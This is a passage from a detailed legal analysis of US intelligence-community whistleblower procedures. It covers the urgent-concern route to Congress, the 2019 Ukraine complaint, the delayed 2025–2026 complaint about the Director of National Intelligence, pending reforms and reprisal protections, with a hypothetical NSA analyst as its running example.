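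The complainant cannot ask a court to help, because all three statutes bar courts from reviewing what an inspector general or agency head does under the procedure. The bar covers missed deadlines, mistaken credibility decisions and unreasonable security direction. Congress would have to enforce the procedure itself, through subpoenas, hearings and its control of budgets, and it can hardly do that if it doesn't know about the complaint.

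The conditions for the direct route concern only failures by the inspector general. If the inspector general does everything correctly but the agency head then withholds the complaint, the statute does not clearly let the employee go to the committees. In 1998 the House Intelligence Committee described the route more broadly, saying that an employee dissatisfied with "the absence, or with the accuracy" of what reached Congress could go there directly, and that the employee alone would judge the accuracy. A lawyer for the analyst could cite that explanation, but a court or an agency would probably give more weight to the words of the statute.

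### Telling a committee that a complaint exists

An employee may tell any member or staffer of either intelligence committee that she has made a submission to a particular inspector general, and on what date. She does not need security direction or a decision from the inspector general first. Congress added this right to the CIA statute and the intelligence community inspector general's statute in 2014, and the Title 5 statute has the same provision.

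The analyst could use this right on the day she files by telling a committee staff member that she submitted a complaint to the Defense Department's inspector general on 1 March. She should not mention the surveillance programme, name the people involved or hint at how serious the matter is, because the right covers only the fact of the submission and its date.

Even a message this brief can make the deadlines more effective, because a committee that knows the date can ask about the complaint if nothing has arrived by 22 March. It can also demand the complaint, which would strengthen the analyst's position under section 798. However, a staff member who hears only a date cannot tell whether the complaint concerns mass surveillance or a disputed travel claim, and may reasonably give it little attention.

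### The 2019 Ukraine complaint

In August 2019 an intelligence employee filed a complaint about President Trump's telephone call with the president of Ukraine. The complaint became the main test of who decides what counts as an urgent concern. The Justice Department later recorded that Michael Atkinson, the inspector general of the intelligence community, had determined that the complaint involved an urgent concern and appeared credible. Atkinson sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting Director of National Intelligence, who had seven days to forward it to the committees.

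Maguire did not forward the complaint. His office consulted the Justice Department, whose Office of Legal Counsel advised on 3 September 2019 that it was not an urgent concern. At that time the definition covered only an intelligence activity "within the responsibility and authority" of the Director. The Office of Legal Counsel read this to include the intelligence activities he supervised, but not wrongdoing outside any intelligence activity or outside the intelligence agencies. *“Urgent Concern” Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (Office of Legal Counsel, 2019) therefore concluded that what the President said to a foreign leader fell outside the definition, and that the law did not require the Director to send the complaint to Congress.

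This was a defensible reading of the definition. The President is not part of an intelligence agency, and diplomacy by telephone is not obviously an intelligence activity. Atkinson had taken a broader view, partly because the Director's responsibilities included work against foreign interference in elections. The executive's claim that the Director could act on a second opinion at all was weaker. Congress gave the inspector general 14 days to assess a complaint and the Director seven days to forward it. If the Director may reconsider whether a complaint qualifies, he can excuse himself from forwarding it, even when it is about the President who appointed him.

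Atkinson had no power to deliver the complaint himself, but on 9 September he told the leaders of the House Intelligence Committee that it existed and that the Director had not forwarded it, without revealing what it was about. The committee's chairman, Adam Schiff, made the dispute public on 13 September by announcing a subpoena. The administration gave the complaint to both intelligence committees on 25 September, although under the statutory deadlines they should have received it early that month. The House impeached the President that December over the conduct described in the complaint.

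In October, the council that represents inspectors general across the federal government wrote a letter supporting Atkinson's reading and urging the Office of Legal Counsel to withdraw or change its opinion. The council argued that employees would be less willing to come forward if another official could overrule an inspector general's decision on an urgent concern, and that this would damage oversight well beyond the intelligence agencies.

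The case is good evidence that a bare notice can work, since the committee began demanding the complaint when it knew only that one existed. But the notice came from an inspector general willing to contradict the Director, and it went to a committee whose majority opposed the President. An unknown analyst with a complaint about a surveillance programme that both parties support could expect much less help.

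### What Congress changed afterwards

In March 2022, Congress used the intelligence authorization act for fiscal year 2022 to give the inspector general who receives a complaint "sole authority" to determine whether it is an urgent concern. That authority applies only "within the executive branch," so Congress remains free to reach its own view.

In December 2022 the act for fiscal year 2023 broadened the definition of an urgent concern by removing the requirement that it involve classified information. For complaints to the inspector general of the intelligence community, the act also removed the requirement that the activity fall under the Director's authority. The U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* records the wording that each amendment replaced.

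If an employee filed the Ukraine complaint today, the "sole authority" clause would probably matter more than the broader definition. The problem would still have to relate to an intelligence activity of the federal government, so the Office of Legal Counsel could repeat its argument that a presidential telephone call is not one. But the inspector general would decide whether the complaint qualified, and the Director would have no statutory basis for substituting the Justice Department's view.

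A Director could still withhold the complaint by claiming, as President Clinton did when he signed the 1998 act, that the President has constitutional authority over classified information. The Director could also ignore the deadline, and no court could order him to comply. The clause can also harm an employee, because if an inspector general wrongly decides that her complaint is not an urgent concern, nobody else in the executive branch can correct the decision. She may also lose the direct route, which is for people reporting urgent concerns.

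Current copies of the three statutes do not match because of how Congress re-enacted many of the laws on inspectors general as part of Title 5. It passed the re-enactment on 27 December 2022, after both sets of amendments, but worked from the text as it stood on 19 October 2021. The main text of the Title 5 statute therefore still limits the broadest kind of urgent concern to activities "involving classified information" and lacks the "sole authority" clause. Both amendments appear only in an editorial note, which refers to a savings provision on whether they apply.

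Such savings provisions normally carry later amendments over to the new text. DeVine treats the broader definition and the "sole authority" clause as current law under all three statutes, and the 2024 complaint form also uses the broader definition. DeVine's reading is probably correct, but an agency lawyer looking for a reason to reject a complaint could quote the old wording.

| Statute | Inspector general | Must the broadest kind involve classified information? | "Sole authority" clause | Route round a conflicted agency head |
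|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 U.S.C. 416 | Defense, Justice and others | Main text: yes. Amendment in the note: no | Only in the note | Yes |
| 50 U.S.C. 3517 | CIA | No | Yes | Yes |
| 50 U.S.C. 3033 | Intelligence community | No | Yes | No |

The discrepancy makes little difference to the analyst because the surveillance programme is classified. It could matter to a colleague whose only evidence of an illegal intelligence activity is an unclassified email. That colleague would be safer filing with the intelligence community's inspector general, unless the email implicates the Director.

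Congress did not fix the mismatch in its latest defence act. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (Public Law 119-60) includes an intelligence division, but none of the sections listed there concerns whistleblowers or urgent concerns. PolicyRisk's copy of the Title 5 statute, *Additional Provisions with Respect to Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community*, was updated on 22 September 2026. It still contains the old definition and lists no amendments after those of December 2024.

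## The complaint about the Director of National Intelligence, 2025–2026

In the spring of 2025, an employee of a US intelligence agency filed an urgent-concern complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, with the inspector general of the intelligence community. By law, that office's complaints reach Congress through the Director, even when the Director is the person accused. More than eight months passed before any member of Congress read the complaint.

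### From filing to delivery

Whistleblower Aid's *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026), written by the employee's lawyers, gives the fullest chronology. The lawyers are advocates, but their main dates match those in a letter that Christopher Fox, the current inspector general, sent to the intelligence committees on 2 February 2026.

According to the lawyers, the employee first submitted a single page in mid-April 2025. The page omitted compartmented information because the employee did not know who would read it. Investigators then asked for the underlying evidence and explained how to deliver it. The employee completed the submission on 21 May, which the inspector general's office treats as the filing date.

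Tamara Johnson, the acting inspector general, took the full 14 days allowed to assess the complaint. On 4 June she decided that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but that she could not tell whether they appeared credible. Her office informed the employee on 6 June. Since Johnson had not found the complaint credible, the employee could now go directly to the intelligence committees. The employee gave notice and asked for Gabbard's security direction the same day, and Johnson's acting counsel passed the request to Gabbard's acting general counsel.

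On 9 June, after receiving new evidence, Johnson wrote a second memo in which she found one of the two allegations not credible. The memo did not affect the employee's right to approach the committees. The employee's lawyers say nobody told their client about the memo until February 2026.

No direction came that summer or autumn, although the inspector general's office asked for it "at least monthly", according to Fox's letter, which Bertrand quotes in *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence*. The lawyers wrote to Gabbard on 21 November and got no direction either. Their letter listed both intelligence committees as recipients of copies, so the committees should have known about the complaint ten weeks before they saw it. In 2019, under a chairman from the opposing party, a similar notice had led to a subpoena within days.

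Fox gained access to the complaint in late October, after the Senate confirmed him. Gabbard's new general counsel, Jack Dever, could not read it until 1 December. Three days later the two men raised it with Gabbard. She said nobody had told her the request was pending and promised to act as soon as possible, according to CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay*. Later that day Dever said the White House Counsel would first review the matter for a possible claim of executive privilege, the President's asserted right to withhold certain communications from Congress.

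Gabbard approved delivery on 30 January 2026, 238 days after the employee's request. On 2 February the Wall Street Journal revealed that the complaint existed, and Fox's spokesperson said he delivered it to Congress by hand that evening, though Bertrand dates the lawmakers' access to the following day. Fox took it to the Gang of Eight, the party leaders of both chambers and the leaders of both intelligence committees, who receive the most restricted briefings. Several members and staff read it on a "read-and-return" basis. According to Dever's letter to the lawyers, readers also could not take notes.

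This approval covered Fox's delivery but gave the employee no instructions, so the lawyers had to ask again in Whistleblower Aid's *Notice of Intent to Contact Congressional Intelligence Committees* (2026), dated 3 February.

### The two allegations

The employee alleged that someone had restricted the distribution of a highly classified intelligence report for political purposes, and that an agency's lawyers had failed to report a potential crime to the Justice Department, also for political purposes. AP's *Gabbard's office warns attorney against sharing classified complaint with Congress* describes the second allegation as an accusation against Gabbard's general counsel. But Fox's letter, as the employee's lawyers quote it, attributes the failure to the general counsel's office of "the responsible IC element", which could be another agency.

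| Allegation | Johnson, 4 June 2025 | Johnson, 9 June 2025 | Fox, 2 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political restriction of an intelligence report | Urgent concern if true; credibility undetermined | Did not appear credible | Would probably not call it an urgent concern |
| Failure to report a potential crime | Urgent concern if true; credibility undetermined | Credibility still undetermined | Would probably not call it an urgent concern |

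AP also reports that both inspectors general found the first allegation not credible. In his best-known conclusion, Fox wrote that if the same matter came before him today, he would "likely determine" that it did not meet the statutory definition of an urgent concern. One of his reasons was that Johnson's office had closed the case administratively in June 2025 and taken no further investigative steps. This is weak evidence, because the statute defines an urgent concern by the kind of problem an employee reports, and an office can stop work on a serious problem.

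Fox nevertheless treated Johnson's decision as binding. According to an AP report in Newsday, he disagreed with her about urgency but respected her decision and so sent the complaint to lawmakers. If he had held the post in June 2025, his "sole authority" over urgent concerns might have kept the complaint from reaching Congress.

The public knows the substance only from press accounts. A senior intelligence official and a lawyer for the employee confirmed to CBS News that the complaint includes details of a phone call the NSA intercepted between two foreign nationals. The callers discussed a person close to President Trump. Analysts could not determine whether they were gossiping or deliberately spreading false information, according to CBS News' *DNI whistleblower complaint includes details about intercept of call between foreign nationals*. Andrew Bakaj, one of the employee's lawyers, said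 his client alleges that Gabbard took a paper copy to the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and told the NSA to send the classified details only to herself. Gabbard has denied wrongdoing.

### Reasons for the delay

Fox's letter attributed the delay to the complexity of the classification, a 43-day government shutdown that began on 1 October 2025, and staff changes in Gabbard's office, including a new general counsel.

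Classification is the strongest of these reasons. Fox called the underlying report the most sensitive his office had ever received in an urgent-concern case. The agency that produced the report would ordinarily have allowed only oral briefings to the Gang of Eight. The office had needed to hand-carry only one earlier complaint to Congress, in 2020. Dever could not advise on a document he was not cleared to read, and a careless delivery could have exposed the interception.

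But the 2020 case suggests that officials already knew how to deliver such a complaint. Bakaj also argued that someone could have called Congress to say that a complaint was coming and that its secrecy was causing difficulties. The caller would not have had to reveal the complaint's contents.

The shutdown explains much less of the delay, because it began almost four months after the employee asked for direction and lasted less than a fifth of the total wait. Staff changes may explain why the request got lost in the summer, especially if, as Gabbard claimed, the acting general counsel never told her about it. They do not explain the eight weeks after 4 December, by which time Gabbard, Dever and Fox had all discussed the request. The White House's privilege review may account for some of those weeks.

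Gabbard gave her own account on social media on 7 February. She said she had known about the complaint in June but believed the matter had ended when Johnson found it not credible. She said she learned in December that she had to provide guidance, and then took "immediate action", though a wait of eight weeks is hard to describe that way. She also said she had first seen the complaint only two weeks before her post. This is consistent with her account of December, since she could have discussed the complaint then without reading it until January.

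Gabbard's critics reply that an official accused of misconduct controlled the route to Congress. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Tulsi Gabbard’s hypocritical chokehold on whistleblowers* claims that she placed a "mole" in the inspector general's office and that newspaper articles forced the complaint out of its vault. The alleged mole is Dennis Kirk, an adviser whom Gabbard placed in that office on 9 May 2025 and who continued to report to her. Her press secretary said he was there as part of the transition team and had found evidence that the office was politicized. His position threatened the office's independence, but the lawyers' chronology does not show that he handled this complaint. As for the second claim, Gabbard gave her approval three days before the Wall Street Journal published its story, although officials may have known it was coming.

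The employee's lawyers accused Gabbard of deliberate obstruction. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, called her incompetent. The known facts fit either explanation, and the criticism of the procedure applies in both cases. Even if nobody told Gabbard about the request, a complaint against her waited for months because only she could give the direction and the law set her no deadline.

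### What lawmakers could judge

Warner read the complaint and said he could not make "a judgment about the credibility or the veracity" because of the heavy redactions. Democrats asked for the redacted passages and the underlying intelligence report. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said he was concerned about the contents and the delay.

Rick Crawford, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the House committee, read the complaint with Himes and their staff. He agreed with what he described as the finding of both inspectors general that it was not credible, and called the media coverage an attempt to smear Gabbard and the administration. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate committee, also judged the complaint not credible.

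Crawford's best evidence is Johnson's second memo. Johnson was a career official who had served as acting inspector general under President Biden, and she had no obvious reason to protect Gabbard. She changed her view of the first allegation within five days, after seeing new evidence. Fox gave the Gang of Eight both of her memos, so Crawford could rely on more than the redacted complaint.

His argument is weaker for the second allegation, because Johnson never determined whether it was credible. A finding that a complaint is not credible also doesn't excuse withholding security direction, since the direct route exists partly for such complaints.

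On 24 February Warner and Himes wrote to Gabbard that her office had refused to provide an unredacted copy of the underlying report "due to the assertion of executive privilege". In their letter (Office of Senator Warner, 2026), they called this unprecedented for an intelligence report of this type and argued that the privilege typically protects deliberations between a President and senior advisers. Press reports had identified the person discussed in the call as Jared Kushner, the President's son-in-law. Warner and Himes could not confirm this, but noted that he was not serving as a senior official.

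They also asked whether the President had asserted the privilege himself and, if not, who had. Their argument is persuasive for the intercepted conversation, which was between two foreigners. The administration would have a better claim over any passage recording what Gabbard told the White House, but that would justify redacting the passage rather than withholding the whole report.

### The warning to the complainant's lawyer

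Bakaj had offered to meet some lawmakers or their staff to discuss the allegations. In a letter Bakaj received on 9 February, Dever warned him against it, writing that the secrecy of the complaint increased the risk that Bakaj or his client would break the law, "inadvertently or otherwise", by divulging or mishandling classified information. AP reported that both could face criminal charges.

The warning was largely correct about criminal law, because the secrecy laws make no exception for lawyers. But Dever worked for the official who could have reduced the risk by specifying a room, a time and a list of cleared staff. He sent the warning without those instructions, eight months after the employee had asked for them.

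Dever also blamed the employee for the high classification, saying the employee had put highly classified intelligence in the intake form. The lawyers replied that the form contained no compartmented information and that investigators had requested the sensitive evidence later. If the lawyers are right, the employee kept compartmented information out of the form, as the rules encourage, and Dever blamed the employee for providing evidence that investigators had requested.

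Dever also maintained that delivering the complaint to the Gang of Eight had satisfied the duty to notify Congress, and that the employee could tell lawmakers only that the complaint existed. The lawyers answered that the statute separately lets an employee submit the complaint itself to either committee. Their reading is better, because the right to report that a complaint was filed, and when, is in addition to the right to submit it directly. The lawyers conceded that Dever might be "technically" correct that there was no deadline.

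They asked for the direction by 13 February and threatened to sue. The threat was weak, given the statute's bar on court review.

### After February 2026

The employee still had no direction on 24 February, according to Warner and Himes, who asked Gabbard to provide it. It is unclear whether she answered them, whether the employee ever met the committees, or whether the lawyers went to court.

Gabbard later left the administration after her husband became ill, and Bill Pulte, a federal mortgage regulator, became acting Director on 19 June, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1*. Jay Clayton was Director by October, when *Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026) described his efforts to undo his predecessors' work. The statute requires whoever holds the office to give security direction, so if the request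 was still open, it passed to each of them in turn.

### Section 306 and the seven-day limit

In May 2026, the Senate Intelligence Committee proposed a remedy in Section 306 of its *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (S. 4615). The section would keep the requirement to obtain and follow security direction, but the requirement would lapse if the Director did not provide that direction within seven calendar days after the employee submitted a statement of the complaint.

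Under this rule, the 2025 complainant, who gave notice on 6 June, could have approached the committees from 14 June. However, the employee sends the statement to the Director "through the Inspector General", and the bill does not specify whether the seven days start when the inspector general receives it or when the Director does. Gabbard claimed that nobody had told her about the request, and a future Director could make the same claim to argue that the seven days had never started.

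Section 306 would also leave the employee free to contact the committees but without instructions, so she might not know which staff members were cleared or which room to use. If prosecutors later charged her under section 793, she could argue that Congress had expressly allowed her to contact the committees without direction, a stronger argument than employees have now. The section would not stop a President from claiming executive privilege over the underlying evidence.

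The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes the section differently. According to the report, inspectors general would have to give whistleblowers security guidance within seven days of learning that they intend to contact the committees. That would be a new duty for a different official, and it would give the employee the practical help that the bill leaves out. But the bill's text imposes no such duty, and a court or agency would follow the text over the report.

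The text also amends only two of the three parallel statutes, those for the inspectors general of the intelligence community and the CIA. It leaves out the Title 5 statute, so if the analyst filed her surveillance complaint with the Defense Department's inspector general, she could still wait indefinitely for security direction. If she filed with the intelligence community's inspector general, the seven-day limit would apply, but her complaint would go through the Director, which would make the choice difficult for an NSA employee with evidence against the Director.

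Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, wanted broader changes to the whistleblower laws. The committee rejected his amendment 9 to 8, with every Republican opposed. He then voted against the bill. Gorge News Center's *Wyden Votes ‘No’ on Flawed 2027 Intelligence Authorization Act* (2026) quotes his complaint that it omitted "critical, bipartisan whistleblower protections" that the committee's bills had included for years. Warner supported the amendment but voted for the bill, which the committee approved 14 to 3 on 20 May.

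S. 4615 went onto the Senate calendar that day, and the committee published its report on 5 August. There is no clear record of a vote by the full Senate since then. The House Intelligence Committee approved its own version in July and sent it towards the House floor, according to JNS's *House panel advances intelligence bill requiring new Iran threat assessment*. That version would give the intelligence community's inspector general more law-enforcement powers, according to ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*. Both chambers would have to agree on one text before section 306 could become law. They might do so in the annual defence act, as they did with the previous year's intelligence bill, and could drop the section in negotiations.

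## Inspectors general, other internal recipients and protection from reprisal

The analyst could also take her complaint to someone within the executive branch, such as a supervisor, an inspector general, the Justice Department or the Office of Special Counsel. This avoids the dispute over whether Congress is "entitled" to secrets. However, the branch that runs the surveillance programme then also decides whether to investigate it and whether anyone has punished her for complaining.

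### Supervisors and ombudsmen

The whistleblower laws do not require a supervisor to investigate a complaint, reply to it or pass it on, so a supervisor can end the matter by doing nothing.

The main reprisal law, 50 U.S.C. 3234 (*Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community*), protects the analyst's report to anyone in her direct chain of command, or to any supervisor in the agency who is responsible for the subject, up to the agency head. If she distrusts her own boss, she could instead go to the manager who oversees surveillance compliance, as long as that manager has access to the compartment.

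A report still counts if the supervisor took part in the activity. The clause that provides this covers mismanagement, waste, abuse of authority and danger to the public, but oddly not violations of law. The analyst probably does not need the clause, since the main rule makes no exception for supervisors who took part. She would still be wise to describe the programme as an abuse of authority as well as a crime.

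Complaints that officials are slanting intelligence for political reasons can go to an analytic ombudsman. In December 2025 Congress required training on how to report bias and politicization. It also required five agencies, including the NSA, to survey staff who produce intelligence. The surveys must take place at least once a year for two years and must ask whether staff have reported such concerns to an ombudsman or another appropriate office. The reprisal law does not list ombudsmen as recipients, so an employee should check whether the agency head has designated the ombudsman to receive disclosures, or also tell a supervisor.

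### What an inspector general can do

The U.S. Code lets the inspector general of the intelligence community take and investigate complaints from "any person" about any activity under the Director of National Intelligence. The complaints can concern violations of law, mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority or a specific danger to the public. These grounds are broader than those for an urgent concern, but the inspector general does not have to investigate.

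An inspector general can obtain evidence that a supervisor outside the programme could not. The inspector general has direct access to records and can interview any employee or contractor of an intelligence agency. The agency cannot refuse access merely because the material is highly classified or compartmented. Employees who refuse to cooperate can lose their jobs.

However, the inspector general cannot subpoena an intelligence agency and must rely on the Director to discipline people who obstruct an inquiry. An inspector general who finds that the surveillance is illegal can recommend ending it but cannot order the agency to do so.

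Several inspectors general may have jurisdiction over the same complaint. They are supposed to agree quickly on who will investigate, with help from a forum of their colleagues if necessary. If they cannot agree, the decision goes to the Director and the head of the affected department, either of whom could be the subject of the complaint.

The inspector general must report some problems to the intelligence committees immediately. DeVine lists an unresolved dispute with the Director and a failure to obtain important documents "after exhausting all possible alternatives". Michael Atkinson, then the inspector general, used the provision on unresolved disputes in 2019 to tell the House Intelligence Committee about the Ukraine complaint. The committees' leaders can also request an investigation report, which the Director must then provide.

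### Who can halt an inquiry

The Director can prohibit the inspector general from starting, continuing or finishing any investigation, inspection, audit or review after determining that this is "necessary to protect vital national security interests". Nobody else has to agree. Within seven days, the Director must send the intelligence committees a statement of the reasons and tell the inspector general, who may send the committees comments.

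The CIA director has a similar power over that agency's inspector general, including the power to block a subpoena. The Secretary of Defense can halt inquiries by the Defense Department's inspector general that require access to certain sensitive information, including intelligence. An NSA employee therefore cannot entirely avoid the problem by reporting to a different office.

There is a reasonable case for a halt power, because an investigator who interviews the staff of an ongoing covert operation could expose it, even if every interview takes place in a secure room. But the law gives the decision to an official who may have approved the operation. The main safeguard is the duty to tell Congress, which makes a formal halt unattractive to a Director who wants to suppress a complaint. Delaying the response to a request for documents would attract less attention, at least until the inspector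 general ran out of alternatives and told the committees about the delay.

A halt should not stop an urgent concern from reaching Congress, because the power to halt covers inquiries and the statute separately imposes the duty to forward an urgent concern. A Director's lawyer might argue that the inspector general's credibility check is a "review" that the Director can prohibit. A court would have good reason to reject that reading, since it would let Directors cancel a reporting duty that Congress imposed on them, but a court might never have jurisdiction to decide the question.

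The President can also remove the inspector general, but the statute requires 30 days' written notice to the intelligence committees, with detailed reasons. President Trump gave this notice for Atkinson in April 2020 but immediately put him on leave, so Atkinson did not work during the notice period. Congress later restricted this practice by generally requiring 15 days' notice before a President puts the inspector general on leave.

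In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, including the Defense Department's, without the required notice. A federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful that September but did not reinstate the inspectors general. A legally independent inspector general can therefore still have reason to worry about a complaint that implicates the White House.

### The Justice Department

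If the analyst has evidence that a government officer or employee committed a crime, 28 U.S.C. 535(b) requires her agency to report it to the Attorney General. The agency's lawyers or inspector general would normally make the referral, through a channel cleared for the material.

In 2019, the Office of Legal Counsel sent the Ukraine complaint to the Justice Department's Criminal Division. DeVine records that the division looked for campaign-finance violations, found none and closed its investigation in September. The prosecutors addressed criminal liability but did not settle whether the President had abused his office, which was the House's concern.

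A surveillance complaint faces a further difficulty because the Justice Department may have approved the programme, as its lawyers did with the NSA's warrantless surveillance after September 2001. An analyst who asked the department to prosecute would be asking it to reject its own advice, or to prosecute officials who had relied on that advice.

The analyst should also hesitate before approaching a prosecutor herself. The U.S. Code's main reprisal provision does not list the Justice Department as a recipient, and an individual prosecutor may not have access to her compartment. She would be safer reporting to the inspector general and asking that office to make the referral.

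If the inspector general of the intelligence community has to report possible crimes by a senior intelligence official to the Justice Department, the inspector general must immediately tell the intelligence committees, and must tell them again on learning whether prosecutors will bring charges. When an intelligence agency refers alleged misconduct by one of its civilian employees to the Justice Department, the agency head must tell the committees within ten days. Congress added this separate duty in December 2024, and it appears in the U.S. Code as section 3334u.

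The Senate Intelligence Committee says Section 608 of the pending intelligence bill would require an agency's general counsel to report criminal referrals of current and former employees to the congressional intelligence committees. This could help a whistleblower whose agency accuses her of leaking, because the committees would hear about the referral.

### The Office of Special Counsel

The Office of Special Counsel is an independent agency that receives reports of wrongdoing from federal employees and investigates reprisals against them. It is unrelated to the special counsels the Attorney General appoints for politically sensitive prosecutions. If the Office finds a substantial likelihood of wrongdoing, it normally tells the agency head to investigate and report back, then sends that report to the President and Congress.

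Section 1213(j) of Title 5 sets a different procedure for foreign intelligence or counterintelligence information that a law or executive order specifically prohibits the employee from disclosing. The Special Counsel must send it to the National Security Advisor and the House and Senate intelligence committees, so the head of the accused agency has no chance to withhold it from Congress.

Section 1213(j) does not require the National Security Advisor or the congressional intelligence committees to investigate or reply. The National Security Advisor works for the President and may have helped to plan the programme. The employee still needs a cleared recipient at the Special Counsel's office and a secure way to deliver the report.

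Reporting to the Office of Special Counsel suits a State Department employee who discovers illegal surveillance better than it suits an NSA analyst. The ordinary whistleblower law that the office enforces excludes the intelligence agencies, so it could not protect the analyst from reprisal.

### Protection for the employee's job

Intelligence employees had only general protection against reprisal until October 2012, when President Obama issued the first specific rules in Presidential Policy Directive 19. Congress put them into statute in 2014. Section 3234 now forbids managers from firing, demoting, transferring or cutting the pay of an employee because of a protected disclosure, or threatening to do so.

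The employee needs a reasonable belief, not proof, that her information shows a violation of federal law or rules, mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Recipients of protected disclosures include supervisors, the appropriate inspectors general, the Director, the intelligence committees and individual members of those committees.

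The disclosure must also be "lawful", which matters most when the recipient is in Congress. If the analyst follows the urgent-concern procedure, her disclosure is lawful. If she describes the surveillance to a committee member without security direction, she can argue that he is on the list of recipients. Her agency can reply that the list protects lawful disclosures from reprisal but does not make a disclosure lawful. She is still better off than under the original directive, which did not list Congress.

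DeVine dates specific protection for contractor employees against job reprisals to January 2018, more than five years after the directive. An agency can still sometimes get around the rule. A contractor may not punish an employee merely because an official asks it to, but the ban does not apply if the official has authority to issue a mandatory order and does so.

A larger exception covers dismissals under special national-security powers. For example, the reprisal protections do not apply if the CIA director uses such a power to dismiss an employee "in the interest of the United States" and the agency tells the intelligence committees about it within 30 days. The exception also covers the Defense Department's power to dismiss intelligence employees, which could affect the NSA analyst. An agency would have to explain an obviously retaliatory dismissal to the committees, but the employee would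 already have lost her job.

A separate statute covers FBI employees, and the Justice Department runs their complaints process. *Whistleblower Protection* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, concluded that the department and the FBI needed to make employees more aware of their rights.

### Protection for the clearance

Revoking the analyst's clearance would end her work as effectively as firing her. Section 3341(j) of Title 50 prohibits agencies from revoking or restricting access to classified information in retaliation for a protected disclosure. The protection covers contractors and employees of all executive agencies.

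Section 3234, which protects jobs, and section 3341(j), which protects security clearances, list different recipients. Section 3341(j) lists supervisors, inspectors general and the Director, but not members of Congress. It protects a disclosure to the intelligence committees if the employee follows the urgent-concern procedure. Under a more general clause, nothing in the section authorizes clearance action against someone who lawfully discloses information to Congress. An analyst needs a clearance to do her job, but if she went straight to a committee member, she would therefore have a clearer defence against losing the job than against losing the clearance.

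An employee has 90 days from receiving notice of the decision to appeal within the agency. The agency must find a violation if her disclosure was a "contributing factor", unless it shows by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that it would have taken the same action anyway. The law also requires "utmost deference" to the agency's own assessment of the security threat, which keeps this test from favouring the employee. If she wins, she can receive back pay and up to $300,000 in compensatory damages. If she loses, she has 60 days to appeal to the Director of National Intelligence.

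An agency can suspend an analyst's clearance for up to a year during an investigation without giving her a right of appeal, and the agency head can extend the suspension by certifying that this is needed to prevent imminent harm to national security. Once she appeals, an inspector general normally has 180 days to gather facts and report to the agency head. If the agency suspended her clearance for a year and then revoked it, she could wait 18 months from the suspension for those findings, even if she appealed on the day of the revocation. Agencies are supposed to keep such employees on the payroll during a challenge, but only "to the extent practicable".

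### Employees outside the intelligence agencies

Most other civilian employees rely on 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(8), the ordinary federal whistleblower law. It protects reports to an inspector general or the Special Counsel even if they contain classified information, but it does not protect disclosures of classified information to the public.

It also has a clause that covers classified disclosures to Congress, but only if the head of an agency outside the intelligence community classified the information and the disclosure does not reveal intelligence sources or methods. A State Department employee could use the clause to report that officials had falsified a secret assessment of an arms sale, but not to reveal that the assessment relied on an NSA interception.

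Read literally, the clause may cover very little, because agency heads personally classify few documents. An employee could reasonably argue that it also covers documents classified by officials using authority the head has delegated to them. The clause concerns reprisal, so it does not expressly change the criminal law on disclosure.

| Law | Who is covered | What it protects | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
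| 50 U.S.C. 3234 | Employees and contractors of intelligence agencies other than the FBI | Job | The executive branch, under procedures the President sets |
| 50 U.S.C. 3341(j) | Employees and contractors of executive agencies | Clearance and access | The agency, then the Director of National Intelligence |
| 5 U.S.C. 2302(b)(8) | Most other civilian employees | Job | The Merit Systems Protection Board, with appeal to the courts |
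| 5 U.S.C. 2303 | FBI employees | Job | The Justice Department, then the Merit Systems Protection Board |

### Findings without enforcement

The two intelligence reprisal laws leave enforcement to the President. Section 3234 creates no right to sue, and section 3341(j) explicitly does not permit judicial review or a private lawsuit over the merits of a clearance decision.

Under Presidential Policy Directive 19, an agency's inspector general investigates an alleged reprisal and can recommend a remedy. The agency head must "carefully consider" the findings but may reject them. The employee can then ask the intelligence community's inspector general, who may decline, to convene a three-member review panel. The panel has 180 days to complete its review, and the agency head can reject its recommendation as well. Congress wrote these panels into statute in 2022.

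Other employment laws give employees little protection when the reprisal is the loss of a security clearance. In 1999 the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, held that it could not review revocations that employees said were retaliatory. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel had argued that the Board could review them, and called the result a "loophole".

Courts have extended the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Egan*, the case about the submarine-base labourer, to discrimination and retaliation claims. Jenner & Block's *Fifth Circuit Panel Holds It Lacks Subject Matter Jurisdiction* describes federal appeals courts that refused to hear such claims because deciding them would have meant reviewing a clearance decision. One claim came from a contractor's former employee who had sued under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government.

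A serious argument for this restraint is that a judge may be poorly placed to assess a secret warning that an employee is a spy, and a wrong order could restore a spy's access. But the restraint also gives a vindictive manager a reason to attack an employee's clearance instead of openly demoting her.

### How complaints turn out

The Government Accountability Office examined six intelligence inspectors general in 2020. Over two years, they had received 5,794 complaints and opened 960 investigations, about one for every six complaints. By August 2019 they had closed 873 of the investigations, which took an average of 113 to 410 days, depending on the office. The other 87 had been open for an average of 589 days.

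These figures show that an investigation can take much longer than an analyst might expect when people are breaking the law every day. They are weaker evidence about whether the offices treated complaints fairly, because the total covers every kind of complaint, including some that belonged with a manager or another office, and does not show how many allegations were true.

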